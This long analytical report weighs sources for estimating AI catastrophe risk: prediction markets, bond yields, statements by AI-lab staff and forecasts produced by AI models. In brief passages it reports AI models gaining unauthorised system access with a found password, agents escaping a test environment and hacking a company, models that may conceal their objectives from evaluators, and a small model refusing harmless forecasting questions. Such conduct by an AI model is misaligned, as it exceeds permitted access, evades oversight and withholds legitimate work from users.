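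Multiplying the first two rows gives an estimated 8.75% chance of AI catastrophe by 2100. The 35% comes from Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), and the 25% from another Metaculus question that uses the same definition of a catastrophe. Assuming a constant hazard, the combined estimate is equivalent to about 2.9% by 2050, not far from the expert panel's 2%.

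The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the Metaculus users' 35% for catastrophe from all causes is far higher than the current expert panel's 10% or the 2022 superforecasters' 9%. Metaculus users attribute only a quarter of that risk to AI, whereas the panel's medians imply about half. Multiplying the panel's 10% by the Metaculus users' 25% would give a 2.5% chance of an AI catastrophe. The two Metaculus questions also had different forecasters, and their forecasts have changed considerably. Earlier values of 33% and 40% implied a 13% chance of an AI catastrophe.

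The extinction figures are harder to reconcile. Multiplying the 8.75% by the 30% in the third row gives a 2.6% chance that AI kills at least 95% of humanity. The question *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) stood at 2%, while *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) stood at 1% for all causes. Both can be right only if humans survive until 2100 in at least half of the cases where AI reduces the population below 5,000. A more likely explanation is that the extinction question attracts more users who know that nobody would be left to mark a low answer wrong.

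Another Metaculus question is *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024), where artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The forecast was 2% in October 2025 and 1% a year later, even though between June and October 2026 Metaculus users had brought forward their median date for the first general AI system from 2033 to 2030. They may have become more confident that people can control such a system, but the platform cannot reward them if they are right to be less confident.

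Manifold's 14% is for extinction alone, yet it is higher than the Metaculus figure for any AI catastrophe. Scrooge McDuck thinks that such prices behave more like opinion polls, and a commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* called these markets "mana-weighted polls", in which people with more play money get more votes. Manifold advertises that its forecasts are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average. That accuracy is respectable for elections, but 4 points is twice the panel's estimate for 2050.

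### Betting on something that settles sooner

One fix is for traders to bet on events they will survive instead of on the catastrophe itself. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* proposes markets on near misses, such as accidents in biotechnology or a large meteor passing inside the Moon's orbit. These events happen repeatedly, so traders who are too optimistic lose money as regularly as those who are too pessimistic.

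Short-dated markets avoid most of the cost of tying up money until a question resolves. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket traders gave a 40% chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). At 4% annual interest, holding a position for those three weeks costs about 0.2 cents on the dollar. But the connection between a pause and catastrophe is unclear, because a company might pause out of general caution or because it had found something alarming.

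Scrooge McDuck tried a more direct connection with a series of markets on AI disasters of increasing size. He argues that deaths from wars and plagues roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of at least x deaths is proportional to x^(−α), and that AI deaths should too unless there is good evidence otherwise. The Manifold market on rogue AI implies a 36% chance of at least a million deaths by 2050. An AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 times as many people, so its implied chance is 4.8% if α is 0.3, 1.3% if α is 0.5 and 0.045% if α is 1. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of about 100, and there is no history of AI disasters from which to estimate α. Some people also expect AI to go from causing minor accidents to killing everyone, with little in between. If they are right, no power law applies.

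The smaller markets have their own problems. At one point, Manifold's price for an AI disaster with at least 10,000 deaths was 56%, while the price for at least 1,000 was 55%, even though the second can't be less likely than the first. McDuck admits that he had not decided whether to count a pandemic caused by a bioweapon that a laboratory designed with AI.

### Conditional markets and future judges

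A conditional market cancels all bets unless a condition is met, so its price should be the probability of the outcome given that condition. In Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, the price for AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100 was 34% if AI causes an "administrative disempowerment" before 2030 and 8% if it does not. It was 45% if somebody shuts down an AI system for seeking power before 2050 and 13% if nobody does. It was 13% if deep learning revenue doubles every two years until 2030 and 5% if it does not.

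The unconditional probability must lie between the two prices in each pair, since it is a weighted average of them. Only 13% fits all three pairs, and it fits only if revenue is certain to keep doubling and nobody will ever shut down a power-seeking AI. The market had two traders, and they probably never compared the prices.

More traders would fix the arithmetic, but conditional prices still wouldn't measure the effect of a policy. The price is higher conditional on a shutdown, presumably because a shutdown would show that AI systems do seek power, not because shutting one down is dangerous. Conditional prices can still help with reweighting forecasts by scenario. According to Asterisk, Metaculus has tried conditional questions, but people who use forecasts have not adopted them.

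Another repair is to bet on what experts will say later. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100* is to be settled by a poll in 2100 of philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and perhaps superintelligences. They will judge what probability people in 2023 should have given to extinction or worse from AI before 2075. In September 2025 the price was 38%, with 17 traders. Betting against a price that is too high ties up money for 74 years, so a price as high as 95% could persist even if the panel were certain to answer zero. The poll will also take place only if humanity survives, and survivors may tend to think that the danger was never very great.

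Resolving a market by a poll instead of the catastrophe solves the timing problem, but the price then forecasts what respondents will say rather than the risk. Manifold (2024) hosts a market on the answer to AI Impacts' next survey of researchers. Traders can hope to be paid, so they have good reason to predict the survey result accurately, including any bias in who responds. Different versions of the survey question produce different medians, and a commenter had to ask which version would count. Pooling the market price with the survey result counts the same opinions twice. Reciprocal scoring has a similar weakness, since it also rewards people for predicting what others will say.

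### Reading the risk from interest rates

People who expect the world to end can still profit from betting on it if they are paid in advance. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists in 2030. Caplan would then earn a real return of about 5.5% a year, well above what safe bonds offered, and Yudkowsky can use the money in the meantime.

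Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied the same idea to whole economies in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and people who expect to be much richer soon have less need to. Either belief should therefore raise real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. In the standard model,

real rate = impatience + h + γg

where h is the annual chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Long-term real rates were low in early 2023, and the authors concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within about 30 years. They found that countries with higher expected growth do have higher real rates. The extinction half of the argument has less support, mostly from studies of how people save when they fear an early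 death or a nuclear war.

The method is not sensitive enough to detect risks as small as most forecasters estimate. If the panel's entire 2% risk by 2050 were extinction risk, it would add 0.084 percentage points to the real rate, and ordinary news can move long-term rates by that much in a day. A 50% chance of extinction by 2050 would add nearly three points, which would be hard to miss. Low rates are therefore some evidence that investors are not very pessimistic, though they may not have thought about the risk.

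The real yield on 30-year US government bonds has since risen, from about 1.5% in early 2023 to about 2.5% in 2025, but heavy government borrowing or hopes of faster growth could explain that. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate AI's effect in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes, whether extinction or extraordinary wealth, had become less likely, but bond yields alone can't show which.

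Scrooge McDuck rejects the related complaint, which he attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen, that people who believe in AI doom would be deep in debt if they were sincere. Borrowing heavily is a poor strategy even for someone who thinks the end is probably near, because it is ruinous if the world survives. If the people most worried can't safely borrow much, their beliefs will have little effect on interest rates.

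### Which prices to pool

The Metaculus estimate of 8.75% by 2100 can be included in a pool because it covers the right outcome and deadline, and several hundred people contributed to each of its two parts. Adding 0 to 0.3 to its log-odds is a defensible correction for the survival effect, with the size depending on how many users care about their scores. This gives a range of about 9% to 11%. Because the estimate depends heavily on the 35% for catastrophe from all causes, the pooler should also show the pooled result without the Metaculus estimate.

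The pooled estimate should exclude extinction markets, including Manifold's at 14%. Their errors could be large in either direction, so any correction would be no better than a guess. It should also exclude markets with only a handful of traders and bets on another venue's answer. Interest rates are more useful as a check on the pooled estimate than as an input to it.

If a real-money exchange ever lists a contract on AI catastrophe, its price should enter as a range. Let y be the "yes" price and c the annual interest shortfall. A trader with belief p sees no bargain on either side as long as p is between

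1 − (1 − y)e^(cT) and y × e^(cT)/v

For a one-year contract priced at 5 cents, with v = 0.5, no interest on deposits and 4% available elsewhere, that range is 1.1% to 10.4%. If deposits earn the full 4%, the lower limit rises to 5%, but the upper limit is still 10%, because it depends mainly on what a dollar would be worth after the catastrophe.

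## Statements by people at AI laboratories

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected replies from other researchers, including Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction. More estimates followed within weeks. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* covered video testimonials, in one of which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called his own estimate "ridiculously high". Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, compared humanity's odds to a coin flip. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) reported an estimate from Turner, who had left DeepMind in June. Fortune (2023) had quoted an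 estimate from Dario Amodei three years earlier.

| Speaker | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | July 2023 | AI "will go wrong" | None | "Maybe 10% or 20%" | Fortune |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% | Zeteo |
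| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | AI leads to human extinction | None reported | At least 10% | The Jerusalem Post |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK government | October 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None | About 50% | Irving |
| Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AI kills humanity | Ten years | One in three | EconoTimes |

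Irving's figure comes from a former government scientist. He was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but by October he was chief scientist at Resolution, an AI nonprofit.

Only Hubinger and Turner set a deadline, and people can misreport deadlines when they repeat an estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's post correctly but then gives his deadline as 2030, perhaps because Coxon had written about "the end of the decade". At a constant hazard, a 10% risk by the end of 2030 comes to about 22% over ten years, so the error more than doubles the estimate.

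Some of the speakers warn against treating their numbers as precise. Irving writes that he isn't claiming precision, and that he says 50% to convey that the most basic debates about AI safety remain unresolved. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess", as Axios reported. The 10% figure also appears suspiciously often. Hubinger and Nanda both used it as a minimum, and Hinton told the BBC in the same month that it was a reasonable estimate. It may have become the usual way to say that the risk is serious but its size is unknown.

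Many people at AI laboratories have described the risk without giving a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies declared "a real risk" that AI development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Someone could sign that statement whether they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or 50%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which is no easier to convert to a probability.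 Anyone who assigns numbers to these phrases is mostly adding their own opinion to the combined estimate.

### What companies state officially

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company uses the prospectus to warn investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledges that people inside the organisation share the concern. The warning includes no probability, although Amodei has given one on stage.

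Companies' more specific statements usually describe particular models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, also reports from the prospectus that four Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That conclusion covers only what four models did in a few tests, so an employee could accept it and still put the chance of extinction at 10%, or at 0.1%.

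OpenAI's announcement in September that it was holding back a powerful new model was likewise a judgement about one model. System cards, the reports that companies publish about the models they release, are also limited to particular models. The International AI Safety Report, which is not a company document, covers many systems, but its conclusion is similarly narrow because it concerns today's systems. Axios cites the 2026 edition for the finding that these systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

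The risk from today's model can be low even if the risk over a decade is high. Suppose a company's current model has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of the next nine models is twice as dangerous as the one before. The total risk from all ten is about 10%, and the current model contributes about a thousandth of that. Converting an official finding about a current model into an estimate for 2050 therefore requires substantial assumptions about its successors.

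### Reasons to overstate or understate

People who suspect laboratory staff of exaggerating point to what the staff and their employers stand to gain. Attention is the easiest gain to measure. Hubinger's post had 40.2 million views when Zeteo copied it, while Wolfe's reply, in which he declined to give a number, had 506,000. Hubinger has a more prominent job and posted first, so the eightyfold difference can't all be due to his giving a number.

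Companies may also gain money and influence from warning about catastrophe. The State of AI, a news site, argues that talk of existential risk was for years an easy way for Anthropic to set itself apart from competitors. A warning that a product could end civilisation also implies that the product is very powerful, which may appeal to some investors. Companies that want particular rules have a reason to stress the danger those rules address. Shendruk suspects that talk of extinction also distracts the public from the harm AI is already doing and from who profits from it.

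Other incentives push the estimates down. A company's officers and directors sign its prospectus and can be liable if it misleads investors, so few lawyers would want a percentage in it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question in September of how lawyers would word such a risk. But the law gives companies more reason to fear omitting a risk than including one. According to Mills, Anthropic's section on risks is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. Because the list is so long, the inclusion of existential risk is weak evidence of how likely the company thinks it is.

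Colleagues can discourage frankness too. Researchers in the video testimonials complained that laboratories celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear. He has left the company and is arguing for a position, though he is describing people he worked with.

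Statements are harder to explain as marketing when the speaker loses something by making them. By June 2025, at least ten people had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Coxon left Anthropic weeks before a stock market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion. Drake Thomas, who still worked there, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and Zeteo asked whether he would really do so once the listing brought in billions. A resignation is good evidence that someone is sincere but poor evidence for any particular estimate of the risk, since someone who put it at 3% might also resign.

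Turner and Irving, the former employees, gave higher figures than Hubinger and Nanda. People may speak more freely after leaving, or the most worried people may be the ones who leave. Hubinger and Nanda also stated only minimums, so the real difference may be smaller. Comparing what one person said before and after leaving would be more informative.

Private records, such as executives' messages released in a lawsuit, would be the best evidence. If they contained higher figures than the executives gave in interviews, Coxon would be right about the executives, while lower figures would support the marketing theory. The timing of public statements is weaker evidence. Amodei's estimate rose by 0.3 to 1.1 in log-odds from 2023 to 2025, as we would expect if fundraising drove it, but two years of AI progress could easily have had the same effect.

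### Selection without exaggeration

Public estimates can be far above what most staff believe even if every speaker is sincere. Imagine a laboratory with 1,000 employees whose median estimate of the risk is 3%. Their log-odds follow a normal distribution with a variance of 2.25, and their willingness to speak publicly is proportional to their odds. The formula for selection in surveys, with k = 1, then adds 2.25 to the log-odds of the median:

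−3.48 + 2.25 = −1.23, which is a probability of about 23%

About 200 of the 1,000 employees put the risk at 10% or more. If 20 people speak publicly, about 15 of them will give a figure that high. Although none of them has exaggerated, the median speaker is more worried than 93% of the staff.

It is a strong assumption that willingness to speak is proportional to the odds a person gives to catastrophe, because it makes someone who believes 25% about 33 times as likely to speak as someone who believes 1%. If willingness rises only with the square root of the odds, the median speaker's estimate is about 9%. If willingness is proportional to the odds, and the coverage each speaker gets also rises with the square root of the odds, the median estimate that reaches the public is about 47%, compared with a median belief of 3% within the laboratory.

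The model leaves out people who speak up because they find the fears absurd, as LeCun seems to. Including them would lower the speakers' median, but they don't always give a number. LeCun, for example, made a comparison with nuclear war instead.

Reversing the calculation requires a value for k, which nobody has measured for public statements. If k could be anywhere from 0 to 1, a median of 23% among speakers is consistent with a median between 3% and 23% among staff.

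### What insiders know

Laboratory staff have information that other forecasters lack, because they see models before release and know how well the safety research is going. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. The company also said that its ability to measure its models' alignment may decline as they get better at concealing their objectives. Employees presumably knew this long before investors did.

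The statements from September and October are also more recent than the best panel data. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts finished answering on 10 June 2026, so the panel's 2% estimate predates the incident in July when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

However, knowledge of the models is only part of what is needed to estimate the risk, which also depends on how governments and armies respond. If inside knowledge were the main reason for high estimates, researchers in industry would probably be more worried than academics. Karanam found that 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI, with about the same share in both groups. This is weak evidence against giving extra weight to estimates from people at AI laboratories, because most companies are not frontier laboratories and, according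 to Grace, only 4% of the people invited answered Karanam's survey. Company leaders' past predictions of AI progress are a better test, because they can be compared with what happened.

The facts that insiders disclose may be more useful than their probability estimates. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Other forecasters can check that claim and adjust their own estimates. Giving Hubinger's estimate extra weight for the same knowledge would then count it twice.

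Double counting is also a risk among the speakers, because many of them have worked together or read the same arguments. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016. Anna Wang, who moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, described Coxon's fears as "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Zeteo gathered statements that nine experts made within 72 hours, and several were replies to Coxon or Hubinger.

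If n people are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average contains as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, nine people are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of additional colleagues can bring the total above 2. A simple precaution is to group speakers who have shared an employer or a close research community, take the median of each group and enter it once. Repeated statements by one person should count once too. Amodei's "10% or 20%", his 25% and the "10–25%" that journalists now quote are all one man's opinion.

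### Anonymous answers

Anonymous surveys remove most of the pressure that named speakers face. *Existential risk from AI survey results* includes answers from people who gave OpenAI as their affiliation, though nobody gave DeepMind. *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey* describes the method. The survey went to about 117 people working on long-term AI issues, and 44 replied. The first of its two main questions asked how likely it was that too little technical safety research would make the future drastically less valuable than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for the first question and 30% for the second.

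These figures are similar to those that safety researchers now give under their own names, which suggests that speaking publicly does not inflate their estimates much. But the survey is several years old, and the future could lose most of its value without anyone being killed. The survey also went to people who already worked on AI risk, so it doesn't measure what a laboratory's engineers or sales staff think.

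An anonymous survey of everyone at one laboratory would be more useful than further interviews. It should ask how likely respondents think an AI catastrophe is by 2050, and whether they have ever discussed the risk in public. Comparing the estimates of those who have and those who haven't would give a direct estimate of k.

### How to use the statements

Named statements are good evidence that some people who build AI, at more than one company, sincerely fear that it will kill everyone. The people who made these statements are not a representative sample of laboratory staff, so averaging the statements doesn't give the staff's opinion.

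Someone who still wants to include the laboratories in the pool can enter them once, as a range. Hubinger and Turner gave the only figures with deadlines, and the midpoint between 10% and one in three, in log-odds, is 19%. Subtracting between 0 and 2.25 from the log-odds to correct for selection gives about 2% to 19% for an AI catastrophe by 2050. This treats both figures as point estimates, although they are lower bounds for catastrophe. An input this uncertain should get little weight, and the pooled result should be reported with and without it.

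## Forecasts made by AI systems

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast a 7.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and Anthropic's Opus 5 forecast 1.5%. The models answer the same questions every week for AIRO, a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched that month. Their forecasts therefore avoid the bias that arises because laboratory staff choose whether to talk about the risk in public. The forecasts may still be biased in other ways, because the models were trained on what people say about AI risk, by companies with an interest in the subject.

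### What AIRO asks

AIRO uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI ability into one score, with at most one model from each family. At launch, the four models came from only two developers, OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5). The Forecasting Research Institute lets each model choose its own web searches and read the results. Each model then submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources, and AIRO publishes the unweighted median of the four models' probabilities.

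The Forecasting Research Institute collected the launch forecasts on 10 September. The last column gives the average yearly risk since the previous deadline, calculated from these forecasts.

| Deadline | Catastrophe from any cause | AI catastrophe | Yearly risk from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2030 | 1.1% | 0.47% | 0.14% |
| 2050 | 8.5% | 6% | 0.29% |
| 2100 | 19% | 12.3% | 0.14% |

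In the models' forecasts, yearly risk is highest in the 2030s and 2040s, at almost 30 times the risk in the first 12 months. The institute's expert panel gave lower figures for AI catastrophe, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The two sets of forecasts differ almost entirely on AI. For 2050, subtracting the risk of AI catastrophe from the risk of catastrophe from any cause leaves roughly 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts.

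The median is sensitive to which models are included. With four forecasts, it is the average of the middle two. For 2050, those two average 6% and neither can exceed 7.5%, so both are at least 4.5% and Opus 5 is a clear outlier. If a new model replaced GPT-6 Astra and gave the same forecast as Opus 5, the median would fall from 6% to between 3% and 3.75%.

The 2050 figure may already have changed. In an October column, Harford gave it as less than 5%, but he also gave the launch figure of 8.5% for catastrophe from any cause. Either a weekly run had lowered the AI figure or the column contains an error. Anyone who uses AIRO should record the date and the four models with the number.

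### What the models expect if AI improves faster

AIRO also asks each model to forecast the highest ECI score six months later. The median forecast for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts the probability of catastrophe again, assuming the ECI score equals the 75th percentile of that model's forecast, a level it gives a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. Under this assumption, the ensemble's forecast for the 2030 deadline rose by a factor of 1.42, which would turn 0.47% into about 0.67%.

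According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the expert panel's 2030 forecast was 1% under rapid progress, over 12 times the 0.08% under slow progress. The two results are compatible because a moderately good half-year for AI is a much smaller change than going from slow to rapid progress.

A factor of 1.42 also limits how high a model's forecasts for slower progress can consistently be. If a higher score never means a lower risk, the top quarter of outcomes must supply at least 1.42/4, or 35.5%, of the total probability. Forecasts for the other three-quarters can then average at most 0.86 times the unconditional forecast, so a model's forecasts are inconsistent if they are barely lower when progress is slow.

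Alexander's list of open problems, published in November 2026, begins with conditional forecasts. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI systems were still worse at conditional forecasting than top superforecasters, but they expected gradual improvement and hoped to have a better measure within months.

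His second problem is causation, which also limits conditional markets. Weak regulation could produce both a high ECI score and a higher risk, so a government can't use the factor of 1.42 to work out how much safer the world would be if progress were slower. One possible remedy is to have an AI system forecast every combination of the relevant background facts. Ten yes-or-no facts make 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel. The institute is studying causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

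### What parity with superforecasters means

The main argument for taking AIRO seriously is that AI systems now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters do. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked first, closely followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

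ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark, has two kinds of question. Dataset questions come from templates filled with economic, financial, conflict and other data, while market questions come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. Nobody knows the outcomes when the models answer, so, as Epoch AI points out, no model can have learned them in training. This matters when comparing models. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested 15 models without web access on questions from Manifold. Leading models appeared 35.8% better than small ones, but the gap was only 8.9% on questions that resolved after all the models' training had ended.

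Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters gave their answers in July 2024 and worked largely alone, with little updating. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute concedes that its comparison grows less reliable with time. More recent contests still give a similar result. De Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds an AI forecasting system, reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament that August. In December, Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

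Parity on these questions is weaker evidence about AIRO than it may seem. The system that led ForecastBench is specialised, whereas AIRO uses general models, which Alexander estimates are about six months behind. More importantly, ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price from ten days before the forecast is due with each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how useful that price is, using an index on which always answering 50% scores 50.

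| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models lacked the search tools that AIRO's models have, so AIRO's models should do better than 51.5 without a market price. But most of the baseline models' skill on these questions came from human traders. A model can do well on an ordinary question by copying a good price, but the only estimates it can copy for AI catastrophe are ones that nobody has been able to check.

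ForecastBench also measures accuracy on rare events poorly. About half of its market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, but the Brier score hardly penalises errors in that range. If a model says 5% for events that really have a 0.5% chance, the tenfold error worsens its score by only 0.002 per question on average. That is less than an eighth of the superforecasters' 0.017 lead over the market, so a system could match them on ForecastBench and still be wrong by a factor of ten about every small risk.

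AI progress, the third problem on Alexander's list, is the most relevant to catastrophe. He writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, though some experts don't agree that there is a problem. In summer 2026, these forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year. AI solved one by November. Todd also found that superforecasters underestimate AI progress, and an AI system that matches them overall may do the same.

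### How far the models repeat human estimates

AIRO's figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100 are close to those of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, who gave 0.35%, 5% and 12%. For 2100, AIRO gives 12.3%, a difference of only 0.03 in log-odds. The match may be a coincidence, and the models could just as easily have found the expert panel's lower figures from 2026. But the tournament's results have been online for years, so the agreement can't count as independent confirmation.

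Human estimates could have raised or lowered the AI forecasts. In the model used earlier for the tournament's briefing papers, a forecast moves a fraction w of the way, in log-odds, towards a number the forecaster has seen. If w is 0.5 and AIRO's models were drawn towards the expert panel's 2%, their 6% forecast for 2050 would have been about 17% without that influence. If they were instead drawn towards Amodei's 25%, it would have been about 1.2%.

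The estimates that models retrieve may also be inaccurate. The institute's post launching AIRO describes Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction within the next few decades. A model that retrieves the post may treat a vague remark as a precise forecast.

Some evidence suggests that language models closely follow numbers they have seen. GPT-4.5 was the best language model in an earlier ForecastBench comparison, reported in Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* Good Judgment notes that the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. This suggests copying but doesn't prove it, since a good forecaster would often agree with a good market.

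Other results show more independence between AI forecasts and market prices. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that its AI system was slightly less accurate than the price on heavily traded markets. The best combination of the two gave the system about a third of the weight and was more accurate than either alone, so the AI forecasts must have contained some information that the price lacked.

The models also tend to make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 resolved questions to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without web search. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the formula used for laboratory staff, four models with that correlation provide as much information as 1.2 independent ones. AIRO's models may have even more in common because they come from only two companies.

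Spiro also compared the models' errors with those of Metaculus users across five subject areas. Before the release of ChatGPT, the two patterns of error had a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data, though five areas provide only weak evidence. If the models did learn these biases, removing every published estimate of AI risk from their searches would not remove them.

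### Training and wording

Developers train their models to answer in particular ways, and they have reason to care how the models answer questions about AI risk. A company might teach its model not to alarm users, which would push forecasts down, or to take the company's own safety warnings seriously, which would push them up. Spiro lists this kind of training as one possible reason that models from different companies make similar errors. Nobody knows how much this training affects forecasts of AI catastrophe.

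In AIRO's launch figures, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 gave at least 4.5% for 2050, three times the figure from the company's Opus 5. The figures therefore don't show a simple company effect, but two models from one company can differ for many reasons and still share a bias.

A prompt's wording can affect whether a model answers. One small model in Douven's study, LLaMA 3.1 8B, at first refused 22.6% of the questions because it treated them as politically sensitive. Most of the refusals disappeared after Douven added a neutral message that presented the task as an academic exercise in calibration. Such a message might also change the probabilities the model gives.

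### Tests that could separate these effects

The simplest way to test how much models rely on earlier estimates is for the organisers to run each model twice on the same catastrophe questions, once with normal searches and once with pages containing such estimates blocked. ForecastBench has done something similar with market prices. According to Dominus, seeing the price typically improved the score by 15.7 points in 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts. That experiment shows how much models use a number when they have one, but not how much of AIRO's 6% comes from human estimates.

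A filter can't remove what a model learned in training, so a second test would add information instead. Suppose the organisers give a model a made-up expert median of 1% in some runs and 20% in others, and its forecast rises from 4% to 8%. The made-up medians differ by 3.21 in log-odds and the forecasts by 0.74, so w is 0.74/3.21, or 0.23. This would measure only the effect of estimates supplied in the test, and the total dependence would probably be greater.

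The organisers could test for effects of wording by asking for the chance that no catastrophe happens, or for a "1-in-X" figure, and checking whether the answers agree. They could try more wordings with models than with people, who tire of answering the same question repeatedly. Effects of training are harder to isolate. Developers could compare a model's forecasts before and after the training stage that shapes how it answers, but outsiders could do so only for models whose earlier versions are public.

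Until such results exist, the direction of AIRO's bias is unknown, so the pooler has no basis for shifting its log-odds. The pooler should enter AIRO's forecast once, not as four separate forecasts, with a range at least as wide as the spread between its models. For 2050, that means 6% with a range of 1.5% to 7.5%. Applying the same distances in log-odds to the 12.3% for 2100 gives about 3% to 15%. Because the models may be repeating human estimates already in the pool, the pooler should also show the result without AIRO.

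## Scoring each venue on questions that have already resolved

Most of the venues have also produced estimates for questions whose outcomes are now known. Scoring a venue means collecting those questions, recording the probability it assigned to each actual outcome, and checking whether its errors lean in one direction. It is harder to decide whether the cause of that lean would also affect the venue's estimates of catastrophe risk.

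A single unexpected outcome is weak evidence that a venue is biased, because outcomes that even a well-calibrated venue rates unlikely sometimes happen. Several unexpected outcomes in the same direction suggest a bias, provided they are independent of each other.

### The 2022 tournament, three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts. Four of the questions asked how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute's summary gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI achieved.

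| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
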